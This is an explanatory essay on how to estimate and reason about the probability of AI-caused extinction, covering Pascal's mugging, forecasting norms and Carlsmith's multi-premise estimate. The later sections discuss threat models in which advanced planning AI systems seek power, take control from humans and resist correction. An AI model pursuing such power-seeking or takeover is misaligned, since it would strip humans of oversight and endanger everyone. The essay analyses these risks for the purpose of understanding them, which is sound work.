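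The remaining possibility is that Cowen was applying a rule that anything unproven has a probability of zero. Alexander compares this with the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. As he tells it, doctors found no study of whether the virus spread between people and announced that there was no evidence that it did, although they also had no evidence that it didn't. A lack of evidence can justify a low estimate when there is a good base rate. For example, an untested drug probably doesn't cure cancer, because most drugs don't. There is no such base rate for the starship.

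Cowen may have been arguing about the burden of proof rather than the probability of extinction. In a May 2023 EconTalk interview, *Tyler Cowen on the Risks and Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, he argued that people worried about AI need a more convincing case and are too willing to empower the state against a risk that is far from certain. A society can reasonably demand strong evidence before it restricts people's freedom, as a court does before it convicts. But a weak case for regulation doesn't show that extinction is improbable, just as an acquittal doesn't show that the defendant is probably innocent.

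### Does total ignorance mean 50 percent?

Alexander ended with his own rule. If someone asks whether "bloxors" are "greeblic" and you don't know what either word means, you should say there is a 50 percent chance that they are. He argued that anyone who gives another number must be relying on more than ignorance and should make a case for it.

The rule is an instance of the principle of insufficient reason, which gives equal probabilities to outcomes when there is no reason to think one more likely than another. The principle works for a die because the six faces are physically alike. Without such a symmetry, the answer depends on how someone divides up the outcomes. Three people who know nothing about the future of AI might divide them like this:

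| List of outcomes | Probability of extinction |
|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction; it does not | 1/2 |
| AI causes human extinction; humanity survives in control of AI; humanity survives with AI in control | 1/3 |
| AI causes human extinction; 99 different futures in which it does not | 1/100 |

Each list covers every possibility once, and all three people follow the principle correctly. A fourth could reach 3/4 by splitting extinction into death by pandemic, by war and by any other means, while keeping survival as a single item. All four are equally ignorant, so their ignorance can't determine the number.

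The rule fails even if it is applied only to yes-or-no questions. Someone who considers the three outcomes in the second row separately and gives each a 50 percent chance has probabilities that add up to 150 percent. Like Mr B with his odds on rain, they can end up with bets that lose money whatever happens.

Fifty percent is easier to defend for the claim that bloxors are greeblic than for AI causing extinction, because a person who doesn't understand "greeblic" has no more reason to think bloxors are greeblic than to think they aren't. People do understand "extinct", and they know a good deal about computers, companies and governments. Alexander didn't apply the 50 percent rule to AI. He says his 33 percent came from thinking about the question at length. He is right that Cowen needs to give reasons for a low number, but a person who says 50 percent needs to give reasons too.

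Mowshowitz made the same mistake in the opposite direction. He suggested that a true agnostic should consider the possible arrangements of matter, or the possible minds, and notice how few contain anything people value. This makes doom nearly certain, but only because he chose to count arrangements of matter, and nobody has shown that the future will be drawn from them at random. His argument about fast, copyable machines doesn't depend on the counting, so it could still be right.

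### Doubts about confident forecasts of doom

Cowen is on firmer ground against people who are almost sure that AI will kill everyone. A forecast of 95 percent needs a very reliable model, and no model of AI catastrophe has a track record. (The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further and object to using such forecasts in policy at all.)

The AI researcher Richard Ngo ran into this problem while debating Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI risk. In *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms*, Ngo (2023) blames part of the difficulty on two different ways of reporting beliefs. People who follow "inside view norms" report what their own model implies. People who follow "Knightian norms" first adjust for flaws and gaps in their model that they can't identify. Under Knightian norms, someone who cannot imagine any future in which humans and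 aliens cooperate might still put the chance at 10, 20 or 30 percent, because imagination is a poor guide to such things.

Ngo's "Knightian uncertainty" is mostly model uncertainty, together with unimagined events. He gives the example of someone 200 years ago wondering which science would be advancing fastest in 2023. They could go through every science they knew or could imagine and still not think of computer science.

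The two habits lead to pointless arguments about forecasting instead of AI. One person says the risk is 90 percent, meaning that they see hardly any way for humanity to survive. The other assumes this figure accounts for everything the speaker might have missed, and replies that nobody can forecast the future that well. Ngo advises the first person to say that they see very few plausible paths to survival, because the other can examine that claim whatever they think about forecasting.

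Ngo also describes how people round doubt into a single number. Suppose someone puts 50 percent on extinction, 20 percent on survival and 30 percent on "I am thinking about this in the wrong way". People often simplify such an answer by adding the 30 percent to the side that doesn't have the burden of proof. If the worriers must prove their case, it goes to survival and the reported risk is 50 percent. If AI companies must prove that their systems are safe, it goes to extinction and the reported risk is 80 percent, although the person's beliefs are the same. Ngo calls this rounding unprincipled and prefers not to report probabilities in such areas.

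One reader replied to Ngo that doubt about a pessimistic model is reassuring only if there is some reason for optimism apart from the model. This follows from the formula that Ord and colleagues applied to the colliders. If a model puts the risk at 90 percent but has a 30 percent chance of being badly wrong, someone who would otherwise put the risk at 5 percent ends up at about 65 percent. Someone who would otherwise put it at 80 percent ends up at 87 percent. Cowen's inventions are a reason to start with a low estimate and Alexander's vanished species are a reason to start with a high one, so the two are again disputing which reference class to use, as in reference class tennis.

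Another reader doubted that better communication would settle the dispute with Cowen. This reader thought Cowen's main point was that our civilisation has done well by letting people act on their own judgement without knowing where it would lead, and should keep doing so.

### Permission without a forecast

Read in that way, Cowen's argument doesn't need the claim that extinction is unlikely. Suppose a society is considering 100 inventions and can't tell which will do harm. Ninety of them would bring a gain of 10 each and the other ten a loss of 20 each. Permitting everything gives

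(90 × 10) − (10 × 20) = 700

while banning everything gives nothing. The society should permit them all, even though it can't forecast the effects of any one of them. It only needs grounds for thinking that new inventions will, on average, resemble the old ones.

The argument also works only if the losses are recoverable. In this example, a harmful invention causes a loss of 20, which the gains from the good ones more than offset. Fire has burned down many cities, but the survivors could rebuild in brick. Extinction would leave no survivors to rebuild, so a decision that risks it falls under Knight's exception for decisions that stake everything.

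So the policy needs a further premise. Its defenders could hold that no invention they permit can cause an irreversible loss, but for AI that is the very thing in dispute. They could say instead that the chance of such a loss is small enough to accept. To see what "small enough" means, let *p* be the probability of extinction if society goes ahead with AI and *q* the probability if it doesn't. Let a future in which humanity survives without AI be worth 1, and one in which it survives with AI be worth 1 + *g*. By expected value, going ahead is better when

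(1 − *p*)(1 + *g*) > 1 − *q*

If AI would make the future 20 percent better and the risk without it is 1 percent, *p* must be below 17.5 percent. If AI would make it only 5 percent better, *p* must be below 5.7 percent. The figures are invented, but they show that the case for going ahead can survive a fairly large risk. They also show that it needs an upper limit on *p*, which a radical agnostic can't give. The agnostic can't conclude from this comparison that society should stop, either. (Some people would then choose by the worst possible outcome, a rule that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein has examined for AI.)

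Cowen relies mostly on a different premise, that holding back would be no safer. This is a serious argument, because if equally dangerous AI will arrive whatever a country does, the danger gives that country no reason to hold back. But the premise depends on medium-term predictions about what China will do and whether governments can reach an agreement, and Cowen says nobody is good at predictions of that kind.

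He also presents the choice as all or nothing. Mowshowitz answered that if everyone must board some plane eventually, we should first work on making planes safer. Even if AI is inevitable, delaying it has some value if people use the time to reduce *p*.

### Forecasts and bets in 2026

Cowen has since become more willing to forecast. In a keynote speech described in New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026), he predicted that AI would raise economic growth from about 2 percent to about 2.5 percent, with "human bottlenecks" limiting the increase, and would change jobs radically without causing mass unemployment. If those are annual rates, the faster growth would make the economy about 16 percent larger after thirty years. He may well be right, but if he can predict growth and employment under a radical new technology, it is fair to ask him for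 a probability of catastrophe too.

Cowen still thinks holding back is futile. The Free Press introduced his March 2026 column, *How to Lose the AI Arms Race*, with the warning that America's enemies won't put brakes on AI even if the U.S. government does. In a column that August, he answered "Not much" to a friend who had asked what could stop or significantly slow AI.

That same month, in Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), Cowen asked why people who fear AI don't bet against the stock market. He was answering Tom Chivers, who expects AI to boost the economy enormously but sees a real chance that it will kill everyone, which would make a winning bet worthless. Cowen recommended put options, which give their owner the right to sell shares at a fixed price and so pay out in a crash. Someone worried about AI could spend five or ten thousand dollars a year on them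 and keep everything else in shares. In many of the bad scenarios, he wrote, markets would fall well before everyone died. Few of the people who fear AI buy these options, and he suggested that this may be because they sense, deep down, that "it really won't be that bad after all".

This resembles Ramsey's idea that bets reveal beliefs, but options are a poor test of this belief, because a person could sincerely hold it and still not buy them. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 percent chance of extinction over the next twenty years, or about 0.5 percent a year, and that in half of these cases the market would crash early enough for them to collect the money and spend it. AI would then make the options pay out in about one year in 400, so they would have to return about 400 times their price to break even on those cases. They would also pay out in ordinary crashes, but the price already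 reflects those.

Many people who worry about AI are betting on a boom. In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, Yglesias (2026) writes that the investment advice he has received from people concerned about AI safety has been mostly optimistic, such as to buy shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, and has paid off well. We would expect such advice from people who share Chivers's view. Even if Cowen is right about what the worriers secretly believe, their beliefs are evidence about AI only to the extent that their hunches are well informed.

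The mathematician Timothy Gowers responded to his own uncertainty by joining the advisory panel of the new Mathematical AI Safety Institute. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) explains that he joined because he doesn't know how worried he ought to be and, with so much at stake, wants as many people as possible to think seriously about the question. He reckons that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation, though nobody knows whether they can. Cowen, who has paid for alignment research himself, could support the institute's work and still want to go ahead with AI development.

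## The charge of Pascal's mugging: is the probability tiny or only poorly supported?

Gowers multiplied a small change in the probability of extinction by billions of lives. People who distrust such calculations often call them a "Pascal's mugging", meaning that someone has used an enormous stake to make a negligible probability look important. But many who make this charge are really complaining that nobody has good evidence for the probability, which is a different fault from the probability being tiny.

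### From the wager to the mugging

Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century French mathematician, argued that even someone who doubts that God exists should try to believe. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Pascal's Wager*, he seems to have given four such arguments in one section of his *Pensées*, and only the third usually goes by the name of the wager. It is a calculation of expected value. Suppose that a believer gains infinite happiness if God exists, and that everything else at stake, such as the hours spent in church, is finite. If the probability that God exists is *p*, the expected value of believing is

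(*p* × ∞) + ((1 − *p*) × a finite amount) = ∞

Believing in Pascal's God has infinite expected value whether the probability *p* that he exists is one half or one in a trillion. The usual reply is that other gods are possible too, including one who rewards only atheists. Each gives some other choice an infinite expected value, so the calculation no longer favours believing in Pascal's God.

*Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky, 2007) presents a version of Pascal's wager without infinities. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers to kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. In this notation, 3↑3 is 27, 3↑↑3 is about 7.6 trillion, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents about 7.6 trillion threes high. The stranger's number, with four arrows, is far larger still.

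The threat is almost certainly a lie, but its probability may not be low enough to offset so many victims. A standard way to make Occam's razor precise is to halve a hypothesis's probability for every extra binary digit it takes to describe. Adding an arrow might take eight more digits. That divides the probability by 256, but it multiplies the number of victims by far more than the number of atoms in the universe. The stranger can therefore always raise the expected loss by naming a bigger number. Yudkowsky would not have paid. He worried that an AI built to maximise expected value might pay, and he could not say what rule it should follow instead.

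Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned the problem into a dialogue with more manageable numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to come back with ten times its contents. Pascal gives him about one chance in 1,000 of keeping his word. When the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times, Pascal sensibly answers that so large a payment is much less likely. The mugger then claims to have magic powers, which would make a huge promise as easy to keep as a small one. Pascal puts the chance that he has them and will keep any promise at one in 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶). The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, and the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) extra happy days:

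(10¹⁸ ÷ 10¹⁶) − 1 = 99 days

Pascal sees no flaw in the mathematics and hands over his wallet. The mugger can trap him because he assigns the same probability to every promise, however large. If he divided the probability by ten each time the mugger multiplied the promise by ten, a bigger promise would never be a better offer.

### Refusing to pay

One remedy is to treat very small probabilities as zero whatever is at stake, as Monton recommends in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*. But people can divide any risk into parts small enough to ignore. Lewis (2023), in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, estimates that crossing a British road without looking carries roughly an eight in a million risk of serious injury. Someone who ignored every risk below one in 100,000 would never look, and after fifty years of crossing one road a day, they would have had about a 14 percent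 chance of a serious injury.

*Against the de minimis principle* makes the related objection that a threshold can lead us to ignore even a death that is certain to happen. Suppose a factory's fumes are sure to kill one of the ten million people who live nearby. Each resident's risk is one in ten million, so if we applied a threshold of one in a million to each resident separately, we would ignore the death.

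The other common remedy is to cap how much any outcome can be worth. Many decision theorists favour this, according to *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025). If nothing can be worth more than a billion happy days to Pascal, the mugger's offer is worth at most a ten-millionth of a day. But someone whose prospects are already close to the cap would then have almost no reason to want anything better.

Beckstead and Thomas's *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* shows that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has some unpleasant consequence. Suppose someone can swap a certain good for a 99 percent chance of something ten times as good, then make the same kind of swap again and again. Each swap looks attractive, but after 1,000 of them the chance of getting anything is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000, and further swaps can make it as small as you like. Someone who accepts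 every swap is, in their terms, reckless. Someone who stops at some point is timid, and gives up an enormous possible gain to avoid a tiny extra risk. The only way to approve of every swap and still reject the final result is to deny that if A is better than B, and B better than C, then A is better than C.

Philosophers have not settled on a remedy. For AI this matters only if the probabilities in question are anything like Pascal's.

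### What worried researchers claim

In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback and had just joined the board of OpenAI's foundation, gave a series of lectures in Toronto. According to Wells's *Driverless* (2026), he began with what he called his most important sentence, that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in control, as humans are today, and that nobody could stop them. He found it hard to say what "high" meant, but thought the chance was "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. A week later, speaking as a private citizen, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in the interview *Paul Christiano* (2026) that the risk over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk".

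These are one person's judgements about takeover rather than extinction, though Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die. He may be badly wrong, but even if his 10 percent is 100 times too high, the risk is still one in 1,000, which is ten trillion times the probability that Pascal gave the mugger.

The essay *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* describes asking people who work on AI safety how likely humanity is to go extinct within a decade. They gave figures such as 10, 20 or 50 percent, and sometimes 99. Nobody gave a tiny fraction and then argued that the size of the future made it matter. The essay's writer points out that the people who take jobs in AI safety are the ones who find the danger convincing. Surveys and forecasting tournaments have collected estimates from less selected groups. The writer's own figure, if forced to name one, would be perhaps 1 percent.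 Even that is an ordinary probability, about the share of Americans in prison or jail at any given time.

Yudkowsky (2009), in *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy*, thought that the comparison with Pascal seems natural because people react to the size of the stakes. His example was cryonics, the practice of freezing the dead in the hope that someone will be able to revive them. A listener hears that the payoff would be huge, reasons that the argument would work even if the probability were tiny, and ends up believing that the probability *is* tiny. That doesn't follow, because a large payoff is compatible with any probability. We have to estimate the two separately.

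Some arguments about extinction do have the form that critics object to. A reader of *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* replied that the charge is mostly aimed at the claim that almost any reduction in extinction risk outweighs every other concern, because the future might hold septillions of people. The tiny probability in that argument is the chance that such a future will exist, and a high risk of extinction makes it smaller. Answering that the risk is 10 percent therefore doesn't rebut the charge. The reader's reply is correct, but it doesn't apply to someone who is worried about a 10 percent chance of losing the eight billion people alive now.

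### A complaint about evidence

The programmer Bram Cohen makes the mugging charge in *Pascal's Mugging and AI Safety*. He imagines con artists who claim to be aliens in need of vast resources, and suggests telling them that you would gladly help a real alien but must first see evidence that they are one. He then turns to AI doomsayers, who on his account hold that AI will inevitably bring about armageddon. He seems to object that the doomsayers, like the con artists, have given him no evidence. He can't be objecting that they offer a tiny probability of a large prize, because "inevitably" means a probability of 100 percent.

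Many of these arguments repeat the same misunderstanding. A sceptic says that AI risk is Pascalian, and a worried researcher answers that the probabilities are quite large. The sceptic objects that the numbers have no basis, the researcher cites eminent scientists who share them, and the sceptic questions the scientists' motives. The sceptic wanted a track record or a tested model, and the size of the number doesn't provide either. This complaint is about unforecastability, and it is largely justified for AI extinction.

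The sceptic who calls the 10 percent "Pascalian" confuses a poorly supported probability with a tiny one. The sceptic uses the word because the 10 percent has no empirical support, but then dismisses it as too improbable to bother with, as Pascal at first dismisses the mugger's promise. A tiny probability can be well supported. According to Lewis, the chance of a planet-killing asteroid is between one in a million and one in ten million per century, a figure that rests on the record of past impacts, and most people are glad that astronomers look out for one. By contrast, the probabilities people give for AI takeover are large, but the evidence for them is thin.

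When a probability is extremely small, it is hard to separate its size from how well it is supported. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* argues that our evidence is usually too imprecise to determine the probability of a very improbable outcome, and that this is sometimes a good reason to round it to zero. Pascal could not have justified choosing one in 10 quadrillion over one in 10 quintillion, yet the difference would have reversed his decision. This gives a sceptic a reason to ignore the mugger, but not to round 10 percent to zero, because evidence that can't distinguish 10 percent from 1 percent can't establish a millionth of 1 percent either.

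Thin evidence can still be a reason to lower an estimate. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* mentions the "optimizer's curse", which affects anyone who uses rough estimates to pick the best-looking option. Suppose a charity compares 50 projects, each really worth 10, and its estimates are typically off by 10 in either direction. The project that looks best will seem to be worth about 32, because it is the one the charity has overestimated most. Someone who searches through many possible catastrophes and takes up the most alarming one may be making the same mistake. But the charity should lower its estimate only from 32 to 10, not to zero.

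### The risk, the policy and the person

Thornley (2026) argues in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* that the charge would not be answered even if the evidence were excellent and everybody agreed that the probability of an AI catastrophe ("p(doom)" in slang) was 10 percent. In Thornley's example, everyone knows that God will flip a coin at the end of time to decide whether all of humanity goes to heaven or to hell. A stranger in an alley offers to rig the coin in exchange for your wallet, and you think he is almost certainly lying. This is a Pascal's mugging even though the chance of hell is 50 percent, because the probability that matters is the chance that paying him will make a difference.

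We therefore need three separate quantities: the risk itself, how much a policy changes it, and how much one person changes it. In the table below, the risk and the policy's effect are invented. The last row is based on one commenter's suggestion that almost anyone working on AI safety lowers the risk by at most about 50 in a million.

| Quantity | Example | As odds | Expected lives, out of 8 billion |
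|---|---|---|---|
| The risk itself | 10% | 1 in 10 | 800 million lost |
| The change a policy makes | From 10% to 9% | 1 in 100 | 80 million saved |
| The change one person makes | 0.005 percentage points | 1 in 20,000 | 400,000 saved |

The middle row applies to a government deciding whether to regulate AI. If the risk is 10 percent, a large state could plausibly change it noticeably, so "the risk is high" is a reasonable short answer to someone who says that *society* is being mugged. It is a poor answer to someone choosing a career, because that person must also assume that one individual can make a difference, which is much easier to doubt.

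Thornley thinks individuals can make enough of a difference, partly because almost everyone is within about four acquaintances of a president or the head of an AI company. This is rather weak evidence, because the same short chains connect those leaders to millions of other people, many of whom want something else from them.

Voting is a better comparison for work on AI safety than the mugging is. In an election with ten million voters, one vote might have a one in ten million chance of deciding the result. If the better party's victory is worth £100 to each of ten million people, the total is £1 billion, and the expected value of the vote is £100. Doubling the electorate halves the chance that the vote decides the result but doubles the number of people who benefit, so the expected value stays the same. The mugger can raise the expected value of his offer just by talking, because the probability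 doesn't fall in proportion to the size of his promise. But a vote takes an hour, and its chance of mattering comes from a fairly well understood model, whereas work on AI safety may take a whole career and its chance of mattering is a guess.

Pilots routinely train for unlikely events. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and Lewis puts the chance that an engine failure leads to a fatal crash at no more than one in a million flights. Pilots still practise for engine failure in simulators, and we consider this prudent, even though skipping one session would probably do no harm. Lewis therefore suggests not calling a probability Pascalian if it is one in a million or higher, but leaves open how to treat one like 10⁻⁶⁰. Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, also finds it hard to reject work on the long-term future for its low chance of success without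 also rejecting seatbelts, voting and safer nuclear reactors. He adds that it would be naive to prioritise such work over everything else if its chance of success were one in a quadrillion.

A probability of one in 20,000 easily meets Lewis's standard. The commenter who suggested that figure still thought it too small to build a career on, and another person replied that people would happily enter a lottery at those odds if the prize were good enough. Both accept the figure but disagree about how much of one's life to commit at such low odds.

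It is also easy to overstate the difference that one group makes. In *Pascal's Wager Is Defined by Low Probabilities Not by Large Payoffs*, a discussion thread, Yudkowsky examined a calculation from a talk that was mainly about estimating the value of information. Someone had brought up the talk as a Pascal's wager in support of the institute he had co-founded, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The calculation multiplied the chance that someone eventually builds advanced AI (80 percent), that it would kill us without safeguards (80 percent), that we manage to build safeguards (40 percent), and that current work is the reason we manage (30 percent):

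0.8 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 ≈ 0.077

Yudkowsky questioned some of the inputs but defended the result, about 7 percent, saying that sensible people start companies on such odds. He thought even 30 percent might be too low, since a successful effort would probably owe something to the institute. A critic objected that owing something to the institute is not enough. The critic was right that a donor needs to know how likely it is that humanity survives if the institute gets the money and dies if it doesn't. The critic could not see how anyone could put that probability at 30 percent.

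Yudkowsky made the better point that an extra dollar may only very slightly raise the chance of success in a large project that either succeeds or fails. He would call the project Pascalian only if the whole route to success had a tiny probability. This distinguishes AI safety from Thornley's alley. Heaven would be hardly any more likely if a million people gave the stranger their wallets, but the combined work of 10,000 competent researchers might substantially raise the chance that AI safety succeeds.

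The work might also increase the risk. One reader replied to Thornley that work intended to prevent a catastrophe also has a small chance of causing one, and that people in the field disagree about which projects make things worse. A safety technique might, for example, also make AI more capable. Suppose someone has 50 chances in a million of averting disaster and 40 of causing it. The work then reduces the risk by ten in a million, but if the chance of causing disaster is really 60 in a million, it increases the risk by the same amount. The complaint about evidence matters most here, because thin evidence about an intervention can leave it unclear whether to go ahead at all, while thin evidence about the overall risk leaves it unclear how big the problem is.

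### How improbable must a disaster be before we can ignore it?

The worse a possible failure, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) treats this as a basic rule of safety and thinks that commentators on AI keep forgetting it. He criticises a *Nature* editorial that told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and described narratives about existential risk as fearmongering. He proposes the standard of commercial aviation as a crude upper limit on an acceptable risk to the species. There are about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one accident in 10 million flights. Anyone who wants to set the worry aside must therefore be extremely sure that it is mistaken. Price says *Nature*'s editors can't have had grounds for such certainty, because leading AI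 scientists are on both sides.

This is a strong argument against people who claim the risk is negligible. It has the same structure as Ord and colleagues' argument about colliders. Someone with a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong about AI can't use their own reasoning to put the risk below one in 10 million. It is less clear that *Nature* made such a claim. The editors give no probability in the passages Price quotes. They contrast existential risks with "actual risks" and want people to discuss the latter, which is partly a view about where attention should go. Price answers that regulators will have to deal with both, and that treating them separately wastes effort.

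Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that rubber seals in the booster rockets could fail in the cold, and managers overruled them. NASA's managers said they were aiming for a one in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put the risk at about one in 100. The example warns against ignoring experts, but it doesn't show that people should act on remote possibilities, because the engineers didn't think this one was remote. They also had data on the seals, whereas no one has data on AI takeover.

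The aviation standard has problems of its own. It isn't obvious what corresponds to a flight, which could be a year of AI development, the release of one model or the whole enterprise. And if the bar really falls in proportion to the damage, one in 10 million is much too high. An accident that kills 100 people once in 10 million flights costs 0.00001 lives per flight in expectation. To match that with eight billion lives at stake, the risk would have to be below

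0.00001 ÷ 8,000,000,000, or about one in 800 trillion

No argument about a new technology could establish a probability that small. If we also count future generations, the threshold falls further, and anyone who can describe a large enough disaster is in the position of Bostrom's mugger. Price calls his figure only a very crude upper bound and doesn't say how low the threshold should go.

A more workable version would compare the harm a precaution does with how much it lowers the risk. Suppose that delaying an AI system by a year would lead to 100,000 deaths that medicines developed with its help would have prevented. The delay saves more lives in expectation than it loses only if it lowers the probability of extinction by more than 100,000 in eight billion, which is one in 80,000. A safety test that delays the same system by a day would lead to about 270 deaths, so it needs to lower the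 probability by only about one in 29 million. There is therefore no single threshold for taking AI risk seriously, and someone can consistently think that the evidence justifies a day of testing but not a year's delay.

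## Multiplying the steps to catastrophe: Carlsmith's estimate and "Dissolving AI Risk"

Deciding whether a delay is worthwhile requires an estimate of the risk it would reduce. One way to estimate that risk is to list everything that would have to happen before a catastrophe, give each step a probability, and multiply. The best-known attempt is Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which he wrote as an analyst at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation.

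### Six premises

Carlsmith is concerned with AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, business strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could do with power over people. He calls them APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". He worries that a system whose objectives have gone wrong may try to take power from humans and keep it, because power helps with almost any objective.

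Each probability below assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build APS systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than flawed ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
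| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5 percent. He put the third premise at only 40 percent partly because he expected testing to expose many flawed systems before anyone deployed them. For the fourth, he expected smaller accidents to give some warning, but doubted that countries would coordinate well. A trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and he thought a disaster of that size could still fall well short of humanity permanently losing control.

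Carlsmith warned readers to hold the numbers lightly. His central estimate moved between about 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood, and when he tried low and high values for the premises, the product ranged from about 1 to 40 percent. He also tried a version with three premises:

0.65 × 0.35 × 0.20 = 0.0455

The shorter version's estimate of 4.6 percent is slightly inconsistent with the longer version's 5.1 percent. The three premises together require less than the six do, so they can't be less likely to all be true. Carlsmith regarded differences of this size as noise, which seems fair.

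In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10 percent, without saying which premises had changed. The first two can't account for all of it. Even if both were certain, the product would be

0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.0988

So Carlsmith must have become more pessimistic about at least one later premise, or about routes to catastrophe that the six premises don't cover. He had originally suggested adding a percentage point or two for those routes.

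### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to survive and gave him a 50 percent chance at each, which multiplies to about 1.6 percent. By late March 2016 Trump had survived four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25 percent chance of surviving the other two, but prediction markets put Trump's chance of the nomination at 75 percent, and he won it.

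The explainer *Multiple stage fallacy* uses this case to illustrate an error that Yudkowsky named. The error is to break an event into stages, give each a moderate probability, and multiply the probabilities until the event looks very unlikely. Yudkowsky thinks people can do this to almost any event, including events that later happen, and advises against the method altogether.

Multiplying is correct as long as each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. The trouble is that people find such probabilities hard to estimate, because they have to imagine a world in which those steps really have happened and ask what else would be true of it. Suppose AI is either hard to control or easy to control, with equal probability. If it is hard, each of six steps towards catastrophe has a 90 percent chance, and if it is easy, each has a 10 percent chance. Considered separately, every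 step has a 50 percent chance, and multiplying six of those gives 1.6 percent, as it did for Trump. The correct answer is

(0.5 × 0.9⁶) + (0.5 × 0.1⁶) ≈ 0.27

Someone who conditioned properly would give the first three steps 50, 82 and 89 percent, and the last three 90 percent each. Once the first two steps have happened, AI is almost certainly the hard kind. Few people would dare to give three 90s in a row, especially if they have read about the dangers of overconfidence.

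The list of stages may also leave out other routes to the same result. Trump, for example, won enough delegates beforehand that the contested convention in Silver's last stage never took place. A sceptic who wants a lower number can always add more stages, since ten stages at 70 percent each multiply to under 3 percent.

Jeff Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, defended the method after Yudkowsky used his estimate for cryonics as an especially bad example of the fallacy. Kaufman said he had conditioned each step on the earlier ones, had looked for other routes to revival and found none with a serious chance, and had wanted cryonics to work. He admitted that it is hard to imagine the earlier steps as having really happened, and that his first version had contained too many ways to fail for "other" reasons. But he pointed out that businesses routinely estimate how many visitors will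 become customers by multiplying the share who get through each stage, and said that in his experience this works much better than guessing the total. Unlike anyone estimating the chance of human extinction, though, businesses can see how many visitors buy something and correct their figures.

Carlsmith knew about the fallacy and included the three-premise version partly as a check. If splitting the argument had pushed his answer down, the shorter version should have given a noticeably higher figure, but it didn't. The check is weak evidence, because by then he was used to thinking about the six premises and had tried to keep his probabilities consistent.

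Nate Soares, a researcher who is much more worried about AI, reviewed the argument in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* and called 5 percent much too low. He also multiplied probabilities, but he gave 85 percent to the arrival of APS systems, 95 percent to the difficulty of aligning them, and 95 percent to catastrophe after that, and got about 77 percent. The method produces low answers only when people are reluctant to give the steps high probabilities.

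Soares also objected to the argument's structure. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* classes Carlsmith's model as conjunctive, because catastrophe requires every condition to hold, and Soares's as disjunctive, because any one of several conditions is enough. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* similarly objects that the argument treats safety as the absence of a catastrophe instead of something people have to achieve. If survival needs six things to go right and each has an 80 percent chance, the probability of survival is 0.8⁶, or 26 percent, and the risk is 74 percent. But a worried person can make survival look unlikely by adding conditions to it, just as a sceptic can with catastrophe.

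Carlsmith accepted that he had left out some routes to catastrophe. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, even without strong incentives. He therefore called estimates based on his premises lower bounds. They are lower bounds if the six probabilities are right, but the true risk could be below 5 percent if some of them are too high.

### Reasons to think the estimate too high

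People who find the case for AI catastrophe absurd usually work on something else rather than spend years writing against it, while people who find it convincing stay and improve their arguments. The case can therefore look stronger than it would if both sides had put in the same effort. Carlsmith noticed that he and the friends and colleagues with whom he most discussed the subject were heavily selected for being worried about it.

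Estimates also influence one another. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal imagines a prominent thinker who puts a new risk at 5 percent. Others who read the figure give similar ones, and 5 percent soon becomes the moderate position. If the first person had said 0.1 percent, that might have become the moderate position instead. When several reviewers start from the same premises and arrive at similar totals, those totals are not independent evidence.

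The six premises also depend on the same picture of advanced AI, as an agent that plans to achieve objectives. If that picture is wrong, several of the probabilities are too high at once. Carlsmith had a general sense that such specific visions of the future usually turn out wrong, often in ways that nobody discussing them considered. He tried to allow for this in his estimate, if only hazily, so the published figure may not need a further discount.

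We can't tell from the argument alone whether the upward or downward biases are larger. They could cancel out, but there is no particular reason they should.

### Bates's simulated forecasts

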